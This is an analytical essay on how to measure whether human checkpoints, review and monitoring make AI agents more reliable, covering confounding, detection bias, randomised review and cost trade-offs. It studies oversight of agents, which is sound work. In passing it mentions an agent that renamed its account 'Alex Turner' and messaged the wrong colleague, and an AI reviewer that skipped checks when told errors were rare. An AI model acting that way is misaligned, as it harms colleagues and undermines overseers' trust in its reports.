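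The figure can't establish OpenAI's conclusion that agents still need significant human steering to succeed, because it covers only successful tasks. The published statement could be true whether tasks with an intervention succeeded more often or less often than tasks without one. Suppose 100 tasks succeeded, 60 of them with an intervention. If people had intervened in 80 tasks in total and left another 80 alone, the success rates would be 75% with intervention and 50% without. If they had intervened in 120 and left 50 alone, the rates would be 50% and 80%.

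Even the full success rates would not show how much intervention helps. People tend to step in when a run is going badly, so a 50% success rate after intervention could be a large improvement on what would have happened otherwise. They may also step in because they have changed their mind about what they want. Estimating the benefit requires comparing similar tasks with and without help, as *LongCLI-Bench* does.

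Anthropic's internal figures show the opposite pattern and are equally inconclusive. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It is more likely that better agents needed less help than that the interventions had been doing harm.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that ratio, a researcher who did nothing but supervise would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

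How much an intervention helps may depend on who makes it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Sessions that ran into trouble ended in verified success 15% of the time if the user seemed to be an expert in the task, and 4% if they seemed to be a novice. The analysis adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's broad occupation.

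This agrees with the experiments in which people who knew how to do the task were the most useful helpers. But the model's expertise ratings depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session in which the user's corrections worked might have been rated higher for that reason. Another limitation is that "verified success" means signs such as passing tests or saved code. Anthropic cannot see whether anyone later used the code, so a silent failure could count as a success.

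### What developers do between prompts

Logs don't record how carefully someone read before clicking. Dhanorkar's interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 partly fill that gap. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits before handing over a task, planned it with the agent, watched the agent work and reviewed the result. Hardly any of them watched the agent much. They usually split large jobs into small tasks that the agent finished quickly, and relied on reviewing the output.

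When developers stepped in during a run, it was often inefficient. One developer found that redirecting an agent did not get it back on track, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Corrections after the run also created more work. The agent might change other parts of the code while fixing a fault, so developers felt they had to review everything again.

To save time, they took shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the work had followed it. Others relied on test results, skimmed the code and summaries, or trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One had released a feature after reading every line and finding that it looked right, which a log would record as a thorough review, although they had not known the programming language a month earlier.

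Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the developers' tasks were small. People who supervise an agent for several hours may watch it more or rely even more on shortcuts.

A later survey suggests that the volume of work has added to the pressure. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% said code review was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written. An agent may well miss the same errors when reviewing code as it did when writing it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in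 presenting review as a problem.

### A fall from 75% to 56% in one month

Surveys of companies are less consistent about how much freedom agents have. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology workers, which found that most organisations limit their agents' autonomy. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act without a person. Both findings may be true, since an agent can act alone within limits, but the difference shows how much the results depend on the question asked.

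The technology news site VentureBeat asked companies whether they let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, without human review, or are preparing to do so within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that among companies with autonomous agents, the share doing this or preparing to fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

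The July and August surveys drew separate groups of volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, so the data can't show whether any company changed its policy. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026) puts the July sample at 108. If both had been random samples, the margin of error on the 19-point fall would be at least 12 points either way, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. However, this calculation doesn't account for differences in who chose to answer.

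Plumb notes that final purchasing decision-makers made up a larger share of respondents in August (53%) than in July (44%). The fall also appeared among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share does not explain it, though other differences between the July and August respondents might.

Answers to another question suggest that the groups differed. In July, 49% of respondents said that an agent or AI feature had passed their company's tests and then failed in front of customers. In August, 61% said this had happened in the past 12 months. A figure covering a full year should barely change in a month. The August figure covers only companies that test before release, which may explain part of the rise, but a change in the kind of company responding is just as plausible.

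The June survey makes the trend less clear. VentureBeat's article *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports a share of 66% for June, which would suggest that July's figure was partly a spike. But if the June figure included companies without autonomous agents, the comparable August figure is 47%, which is again a fall of 19 points. The share probably fell among VentureBeat's respondents, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

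The 56% also combines the 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that were still working towards it. A company can drop a plan within a month more easily than it can rebuild a release process, so the fall may reflect changed plans more than changed behaviour.

In the same month, Anthropic made its classifier the default for many Claude Code users, which removed a large number of human approvals. The two developments are compatible, because a company can let an agent run commands freely in a test environment and still require a person to approve the finished change before customers depend on it.

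### Whether overseen agents stay in use

Claims about how long agents last often rest on forecasts rather than measurements of deployed agents. An article from Loyola University Chicago, for example, cites a June 2025 prediction by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. That date is still a year away, and the prediction covers projects, some of which may never put an agent into service.

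Other figures measure whether agents reach production. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have them in meaningful production. Organisations that never launched an agent provide no data on how long deployments last.

*AI Agent Statistics* (Sellers, 2026) comes closer. It reports that 71% of respondents say fewer than half of their department's agents reach long-term production. That is a share of respondents, so it doesn't mean that 71% of agents fail. If the departments in that 71% kept 40% of their agents and the rest kept 90%, about 55% of all agents would last, assuming departments had equal numbers of agents. The figure also relies on respondents' own estimates and does not separate agents with checkpoints from those without.

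To measure how long agents last, researchers have to decide what counts as the same system. In an October 2026 survey described in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model inside a production AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Among those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering. If a new model counts as a new system, many deployments end within a year even though employees keep using the same tool. Following the job the agent does and recording each change of model would be more informative.

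None of these sources follows a group of agent deployments from launch and records their checkpoints. A study that did so would need each system's launch date, the dates when its owners added or removed checkpoints, and the date of any withdrawal. The dates matter because a checkpoint added in the sixth month can't explain why an agent survived the first five. The study would also need the reason for each withdrawal, since a company may retire an agent because it failed, because reviewing its work cost too much, or because a better product replaced it.

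Researchers could then use the same kind of survival curve that describes single runs. Suppose a company has launched 100 agents and withdrew 20 of them within six months of launch. Of the 80 that remained, 20 are only six months old, so it is not yet known whether they will last a year. The company withdrew 12 of the other 60 in their second six months. Each six-month survival rate is 80%, so the estimated survival after a year is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Counting the 68 agents still in use would give too high a figure, because it treats the newer ones as if they had lasted a year.

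Pan and colleagues could start such a study by contacting their respondents again, but their sample is small. Of the 60 systems for which they have an answer about steps, about 41 needed input within ten steps and 19 did not. If 33 of the 41 (80%) and 11 of the 19 (58%) were still in use after a year, the difference would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way, so even a gap this large could be due to chance. The study would need about 80 systems in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 20-point difference.

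## What distorts comparisons between agents with and without checkpoints

Agents with and without checkpoints usually also differ in the work they do, how closely anyone looks for their mistakes, and what else their owners have changed. Some of these differences make checkpoints look useless and others make them look better than they are, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Following more agents for longer would reduce the role of chance, but it wouldn't correct for these differences.

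### Riskier tasks get more checks

Organisations tend to put checkpoints where they expect trouble. Suppose a checkpoint halves the error rate for every kind of task, and a company checks most of its risky tasks but few of its safe ones:

| | Checked tasks | Unchecked tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on risky tasks | 10% | 20% |
| Error rate on safe tasks | 2% | 4% |
| Share of tasks that are risky | 90% | 10% |
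| Overall error rate | 9.2% | 5.6% |

Checked tasks go wrong more often overall, even though the checkpoint halves the risk of each one. If the company mostly checked safe tasks, with the two shares in the table swapped, 2.8% of checked tasks and 18.4% of unchecked tasks would go wrong, and the checkpoint would seem to remove 85% of errors. That pattern also occurs in practice. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, people were involved more often on the simplest tasks than on the most complex ones.

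Differences between organisations, as well as between tasks, can distort comparisons. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) analyses 480 AI incidents, only 24 of which were detected by internal monitoring. It rates 87.5% of those 24 as at least partly compliant with the EU AI Act's article on monitoring after release, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Part of the gap is circular, because an incident that monitoring detected is itself evidence of monitoring. Organisations with monitoring may also be better run in general, as the study acknowledges. If well-run companies are also more likely to add checkpoints, a comparison between companies will make checkpoints look more effective than they are.

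Comparing risky tasks with risky tasks and safe with safe solves the problem in the table, provided that someone recorded the risk before the work began. Random assignment also deals with differences that nobody recorded. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomised review inside each run. Whenever an agent proposed a tool call, the harness recorded the proposal and then, with equal probability, either carried it out or sent it to a reviewer. The effect of reviewing one call is

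b(h) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | h],

where h is everything recorded up to that call, Y(1) is the final result of the run if the call is reviewed, and Y(0) is the result if it is not. Later calls continue to be reviewed at random. Since chance alone decides which calls get reviewed, reviewed and unreviewed calls of the same kind are equally risky on average.

In one set of tasks on a simulated phone, reviewing a tool call that involved times or calculations raised the agent's final score by an estimated 1.8 points out of 100 (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For calls that built a timestamp from a date and time, the estimate was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). Timestamps may be worth checking, but the researchers examined 49 groups of calls, and about two of those intervals would exclude zero by chance even if review had no effect. The reviewer was also an AI model, and the agents ran on small models, so the study's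 design is more useful than its estimates for research on human checkpoints.

Each review changes what the agent does next, so adding up the effects of single reviews cannot predict the effect of a standing rule, such as reviewing every order cancellation. Sawarni and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the effects of nine such rules from the randomised runs, then tested each rule directly in 456 new runs. For eight of the nine, the direct result fell within the model's 95% interval. A company could therefore use one randomised experiment to compare many checkpoint placements and then test only the most promising.

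Sometimes researchers cannot randomise, for instance when a company won't leave any payment unchecked. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) use a method from epidemiological studies of smoking. They gave 106 agents, built on nine models, the same 20 data-analysis tasks and recorded how often each agent chose to inspect the data before analysing it. After adjustment for model and task, agents that had checked more on earlier tasks were less likely to get the next one wrong. The odds ratio was 0.82 per standard deviation of checking (95% interval 0.67 to 0.98), which corresponds to a fall in the error rate from the average of 30% to about 26%.

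The agents were checking their own work, and an agent that checks more may be more careful in other ways too. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a measure called the E-value to judge how easily a hidden difference of this kind could explain a result. If one group has RR times the risk of the other, the E-value is

RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For a fall from 30% to 26%, the risk ratio is about 1.15 and the E-value about 1.6. An unmeasured trait associated with both less checking and more errors, each by a factor of 1.6, could explain the whole association. Differences of that size are common, so the result is only weak evidence that checking caused the improvement. A study of human checkpoints that adjusted for risk would need a much larger effect to be convincing.

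### Closer inspection uncovers more errors

A recorded error rate is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors that someone records. Suppose two groups of tasks both have a true error rate of 10%. If people record 80% of the errors in one group and 20% in the other, the recorded rates are 8% and 2%, and the more closely inspected group appears to have four times the error rate.

The direction of the bias depends on what the organisation counts. If it counts every mistake a reviewer catches, a checkpoint will seem to cause errors. If it counts only complaints and failures after approval, and staff look less closely at approved work, the checkpoint will seem to prevent errors that actually went unnoticed. The comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions may also be biased, because the safety pipeline may not have flagged both kinds of session equally.

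The recorded error rate of an agent that works through an email queue stayed at zero for six weeks, then rose to 15% and later to 34%. Its owner said that the system had not got worse and that earlier failures had been missing from the figures. Twenty-one email threads were stuck, the oldest for 18 days, and the owner had recovered work by hand 112 times. After a repair, failures appeared immediately, and the software retried each task up to four times before setting it aside. The stuck threads prove that the earlier zero was wrong, but not that the true rate stayed level. Establishing that would require checking samples of old and new work by the same standard. If the owner had introduced human approval in the same weeks, someone could easily have blamed it for the rise.

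Public incident lists have this problem on a larger scale. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that companies that invest more in detection report more violations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts depend on who publishes, and that people seldom report controls that worked. For 390 of 487 records, the sources give no information about how the controls performed. The lists also don't show how many agents were at risk, and Jiang and Colditz point out that a rate can't be calculated without that number.

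The remedy is to have the same people audit finished work from both groups without knowing which group it came from. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes this for any comparison of two ways of working and defines the difference in escaped errors as

δ = P(error in A) − P(error in B),

where A and B are the two ways of working. Auditors can examine a random sample if there is too much work to audit in full. They should look at everything the agent changed as well as the product it delivered, because Rahman and colleagues found deleted data and corrupted systems even in runs that a benchmark had scored as solved.

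Seeded errors can be used to estimate what share of errors auditors find. If auditors find 80% of seeded errors and report an error rate of 8%, the corrected rate is 10%. Lijo warns that seeded errors can be easier to find than real ones, which would make the corrected rate too low. If the auditors in this example find only 60% of real errors, the true rate is about 13%.

### Other changes made at the same time

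A company that adds a checkpoint after recent trouble with an agent usually makes other changes too, such as installing a newer model, improving the tools, narrowing the task or writing new tests. The difference in errors between the months before and after then includes the effects of all these changes, as may be the case with the fall in critical errors from 23.4% to 5.1% that Ijaz reported. This usually makes the checkpoint look more effective than it is, because most of the other changes are also meant to reduce errors.

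Human work can itself be one of the other changes. Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, describe a group of agents that spent several weeks studying copper-zinc catalysts, which industry uses to make methanol, and then wrote a scientific paper on the results. People intervened 16 times:

| Kind of intervention | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 1 | Setting the research question |
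| Technical fixes and rules | 4 | A rule for restarting interrupted calculations |
| Changes of goal | 2 | Splitting the results into two papers |
| Decisions and approvals | 9 | Moving computing time to a test of a doubtful claim |

The researchers turned each of the four technical fixes into a reusable instruction for the agents, and none of the four problems came back. They therefore treat these fixes as one-off improvements to the system, separate from the other 12 interventions, which a new project would need again.

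Suppose a company's agent makes errors on 12% of tasks. In the first month, staff find and permanently fix four faults that cause 5 percentage points of those errors. They also start approving finished work, which stops one more point. The error rate falls to 6%, so the approval step seems to have halved it. But approval stopped only one in seven of the errors that remained after the fixes.

The same confusion can make a checkpoint look useless later. If the company drops the approval step after a year, the error rate will rise by only a point, because the fixes are still in place. But if staff found those four faults while reviewing the agent's work, the fixes are a lasting benefit of the checkpoint, and neither comparison measures that benefit correctly. A company should therefore log what people do at a checkpoint and separate lasting repairs from decisions about a single task.

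Such a log can be hard to keep. Fei and colleagues list the restart rule among the human fixes, but elsewhere they say the agents traced the fault and restarted the calculation. A human approval also led to the test that overturned the draft paper's central claim, but an AI auditor had noticed the flaw first. Their study covers only one project and has no comparison run without human approvals, so it cannot show how many errors the approvals prevented.

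The best remedy is to assign tasks at random to run with or without a checkpoint, during the same weeks and with the same version of the agent. A company that wants checkpoints everywhere can introduce them one team at a time, in random order, while making other changes in all teams at once. In the example, the error rate in a team that did not yet have approval would fall from 12% to 7%. Comparing this 7% with the 6% in a team that had approval would give the correct effect of one percentage point.

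### Only some runs reach a late checkpoint

Survivors can mislead within a single set of runs, just as surviving deployments can in the previous section. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1% risk of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% risk. At the start, the average risk is 5.5% per step. After 20 steps, 82% of the runs on easy tasks are still going but only 12% of those on hard tasks, so the average risk among the remaining runs has fallen to 2.2%. A checkpoint at step 20 would therefore seem to cut the risk by 60% even if it had no effect.

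Mixing easy and hard tasks can make a constant risk appear to fall during a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant risk. A standard fit to the results still gave a Weibull shape parameter of 0.53, which looks like a falling risk. Mixing could also produce the values of 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton reported for leading models, so those values don't show whether the risk falls during a task.

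Running every task twice provides some of the missing information. Let S(t) be the share of runs that succeed on tasks of length t, and s the shape parameter for the risk within a task. In Zhao's model, the share of tasks on which both runs succeed is

S₂(t) = S(2^(1/s) · t).

If the risk of failure stays constant during a task, then s = 1, and an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a task of length t as once on a task of length 2t, because the total risk is the same. If the risk rises during a task, the agent is more likely to succeed on both short runs than on the long one. An earlier analysis of repeated runs in METR's data implies that s is about 1.6, which would mean that the risk rises.

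That conclusion assumes that the first half of a long task is as hard as a short task. In four experiments with two models, Zhao asked for either a set number of steps or twice as many, and compared accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time, largely because the agent had more material to read. The METR data don't settle whether risk rises or falls, so organisations should be cautious about basing a checkpoint schedule on them.

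Researchers can avoid this bias by deciding at random, before each run starts, whether it will have a checkpoint, and then counting the results of all runs, including those that fail before the checkpoint. Runs that end because the harness crashes also belong in the count, in a separate category. Alternatively, once a run reaches step 20, researchers can decide at random whether a person reviews it, which measures the effect for runs that get that far.

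### Errors lengthen runs

Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If a company schedules a review every 20 operations, a smooth run gets one review and a troubled run gets four. Runs with more reviews will then contain more errors, so reviews will seem to do harm. Randomising each review does not prevent this if analysts then group the runs by number of reviews.

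Error rates per step are misleading when checkpoints shorten runs. Suppose an agent working alone makes four errors in 80 steps, and an early correction reduces this to two errors in 20 steps. The correction halves the number of errors, but the rate per step doubles from 5% to 10%. Adjusting statistically for run length does not help, because shorter runs are one of the checkpoint's intended benefits.

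Researchers can avoid both problems by counting errors per attempted task and grouping tasks by a measure of length that the agent cannot affect, such as the time a person would need. They can also count the agent's changes to outside systems. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" took 98 actions over 22 minutes in that run, but it made only one other such change, sending a message to the wrong colleague. A reviewer who checked only those two actions would have seen everything that affected other people.

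### Serious errors are rare

If an agent makes a serious error on one task in 1,000 and a checkpoint halves that rate, a study needs about 47,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study with 500 tasks in each group will probably record no serious errors with the checkpoint and quite possibly none without it, which would be almost no evidence of whether the checkpoint works. As a rule of thumb, n audits without an error can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/n, so 100 clean audits are compatible with serious errors on almost 3% of tasks.

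Chance biases comparisons when it influences which agents get a checkpoint. Companies often add one just after something has gone wrong. If serious errors occur independently about once every ten months, the next month will be free of them about 90% of the time even if the company changes nothing. Kondratiuk added a veto after two embarrassing posts, so some improvement was likely even without the veto.

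The opposite decision, exempting a task from checks because the agent has a good record on it, creates a similar bias. Lijo gives an example in which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every kind of task. A company tries each kind ten times and exempts those with at least nine successes. By luck, about 38% of the kinds qualify, with an average success rate of 93% in the trial. After the exemption, the agent's success rate on these tasks will be 80% again, and the company may blame the drop on removing the checkpoint. It should use one set of results to choose the exemptions and a fresh set to measure the agent's reliability on the exempt tasks, as Chatrath and colleagues did with their confidence thresholds.

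Studying errors before they cause harm requires fewer tasks. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* splits the rate of harm into two factors:

P(harm) = P(failure) × P(harm | failure, level of automation).

A checkpoint placed just before an action works mainly on the second factor. If the company logs near misses, meaning failures caught before the agent carried them out, it can estimate each factor separately. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong payment on 1% of tasks and a checkpoint halves the share that go through. About 4,700 tasks in each group would be enough to detect that reduction, a tenth of the number needed if the error occurred on one task in 1,000. But the result applies to the rarest and most damaging errors only if reviewers catch them about as often as ordinary wrong payments.

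### Reviewers and their workload

Pilot projects often use skilled, interested reviewers who have time to look carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers resolved silent defects more than three times as often as beginners, so a pilot with experts could greatly overstate the catch rate beginners would later achieve. In a fair test, reviewers are chosen at random from the people who will do the job and have a normal workload.

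Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. Several people judged the riskiness of the 125 actions in Turan's data, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). If checkpoint reviewers also decide afterwards which results were errors, strict reviewers will record more errors than lenient ones, even in identical work. Separate auditors should judge the results instead.

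The error rate reviewers expect also affects how closely they check. Lijo had an AI model review financial summaries, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the model checked every summary to some extent and let no wrong figure through. When told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the final summaries were wrong. People may not react as sharply, but participants who know that a study is about errors probably also check more carefully than they would at work.

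Reviewers' workload can distort the comparison even when a study assigns individual tasks to review at random. If the study sends half of all tasks to review, its reviewers handle half as many as they would under full review. They will be less tired and have shorter queues, so the study will overestimate the benefit of full review. Sawarni and colleagues assume that one run does not affect another, which is reasonable for an AI reviewer but not for a person with a long queue.

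A company can measure the effect of full review by randomly assigning the checkpoint to whole teams or weeks, so that reviewers face a realistic load whenever it is active. The analysis must then treat each team or week as one unit, because tasks that share a reviewer tend to succeed or fail together. Lijo simulated 16 workers with 15 tasks each and found that treating all 240 tasks as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 88% of the time. A method that repeatedly leaves out one worker brought this back to 95%.

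### Unequal time and cost

A checkpoint adds human time, and often more computing time for corrections. A study that measures only errors ignores these extra resources, which favours the checkpoint. The agent working alone might have done as well if the same resources had gone into a better model or further attempts. In *LongCLI-Bench*, repeated attempts with test results achieved most of the gain that human guidance did.

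One solution is to give both arrangements the same budget. Another is to report time and errors together, along with the price at which the decision changes. Lijo calls this the break-even defect cost:

λ* = (minutes saved per task) / (additional escaped errors per task).

If dropping a checkpoint saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, λ* is 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes. The company should keep the checkpoint if an escaped error takes more than ten hours of work to fix.

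Reporting only one of the two quantities can hide a real difference. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, and a reviewer who spends V minutes on it misses that error with probability e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. An escaped error costs c minutes and an early repair R minutes. Apart from repair costs that don't depend on V, the expected cost is

V + q·e^(−V/κ)·(c − R),

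which is lowest when the rate of escaped errors, q·e^(−V/κ), equals κ/(c − R). That rate does not depend on q. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, reviewers let through 0.85% whether the agent errs on 2% of drafts or on 30%, but they spend about 4 minutes per draft in the first case and 18 in the second. A study that counted only escaped errors would find no difference between the two agents.

Real reviewers may not behave this way. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment almost always checked either everything or nothing. But the model explains why a better agent might save reviewers time without reducing the number of escaped errors.

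Even a measurement of time depends on how researchers summarise it. In a 2025 METR experiment with 246 programming tasks, developers took longer when they could use AI tools. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that the tools added 19% to the time for a typical task but 24% to the total hours. The two figures differ mainly because completion times varied more when developers could use the tools. An organisation that pays reviewers needs to know the change in total hours.

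False alarms are also a drawback of checkpoints. In their test of live AI supervisors, Canale and Soulis mixed runs that were going to succeed with runs that were going to fail, and subtracted 5 percentage points from a supervisor's score for each run it interrupted. A supervisor that interrupted every run would therefore lose points on the good ones. The 5-point penalty is arbitrary, and a company could replace it with its own estimate of what an interruption costs.

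### What the checkpoint is compared with

The measured value of a checkpoint depends on what would happen without it. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers were worth 13.6 percentage points compared with no check, but only about half a point when added to the automatic classifier.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that the choice of comparison can reverse the result. They combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI, mostly in forms other than checkpoints. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But where studies also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed this second comparison, and those studies may be unusual. Still, a company that already uses an agent needs to know whether adding a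 person improves on the agent, and it can't learn that from a comparison with people working alone.

The measured benefit of automated checks also depends on which safeguards are already in place. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested agents with limited permissions only, with fixed rules added, and with both rules and an AI checker. Rules and checker together reduced high-severity errors by 5.0 to 7.3 percentage points compared with permissions alone, depending on which agent the researchers left out of the analysis. Adding the checker to a system that already had rules reduced errors by only 2.7 to 4.0 points. A human checkpoint would probably also seem less valuable in a system that already had rules and an AI checker.

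A study may overstate what human review adds if it compares it only with no check or with an agent's self-check, because review by a separate agent can improve accuracy more than either. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that review by a separate agent raised accuracy by 9.5 and 6.6 points on two benchmarks and increased costs by at most 25%. The best self-check method raised accuracy by 6.0 and 6.2 points and cost more.

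The main advantage of a human reviewer may be that people make different mistakes. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) models this with a probability ρ that all agents on a task share the same error. If each agent is wrong with probability q, the chance that both the working agent and the reviewing agent are wrong is

ρq + (1 − ρ)q².

If an agent and the agent reviewing it are each wrong on 10% of tasks (q = 10%) and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of tasks. If their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 50%, both are wrong on 5.5%. A person who is also wrong 10% of the time, but independently of the agents, would reduce that to 1%, and so would be a better reviewer than the second agent despite being no more accurate. This advantage shrinks if the person simply accepts the agent's answer.

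A useful study would randomly assign tasks to at least four arrangements: no review, automated checks, automated checks with a second agent, and automated checks with a person. Comparing the last two would show whether a person adds more than a second agent, provided that both reviewers see the same evidence and the study records what each costs.
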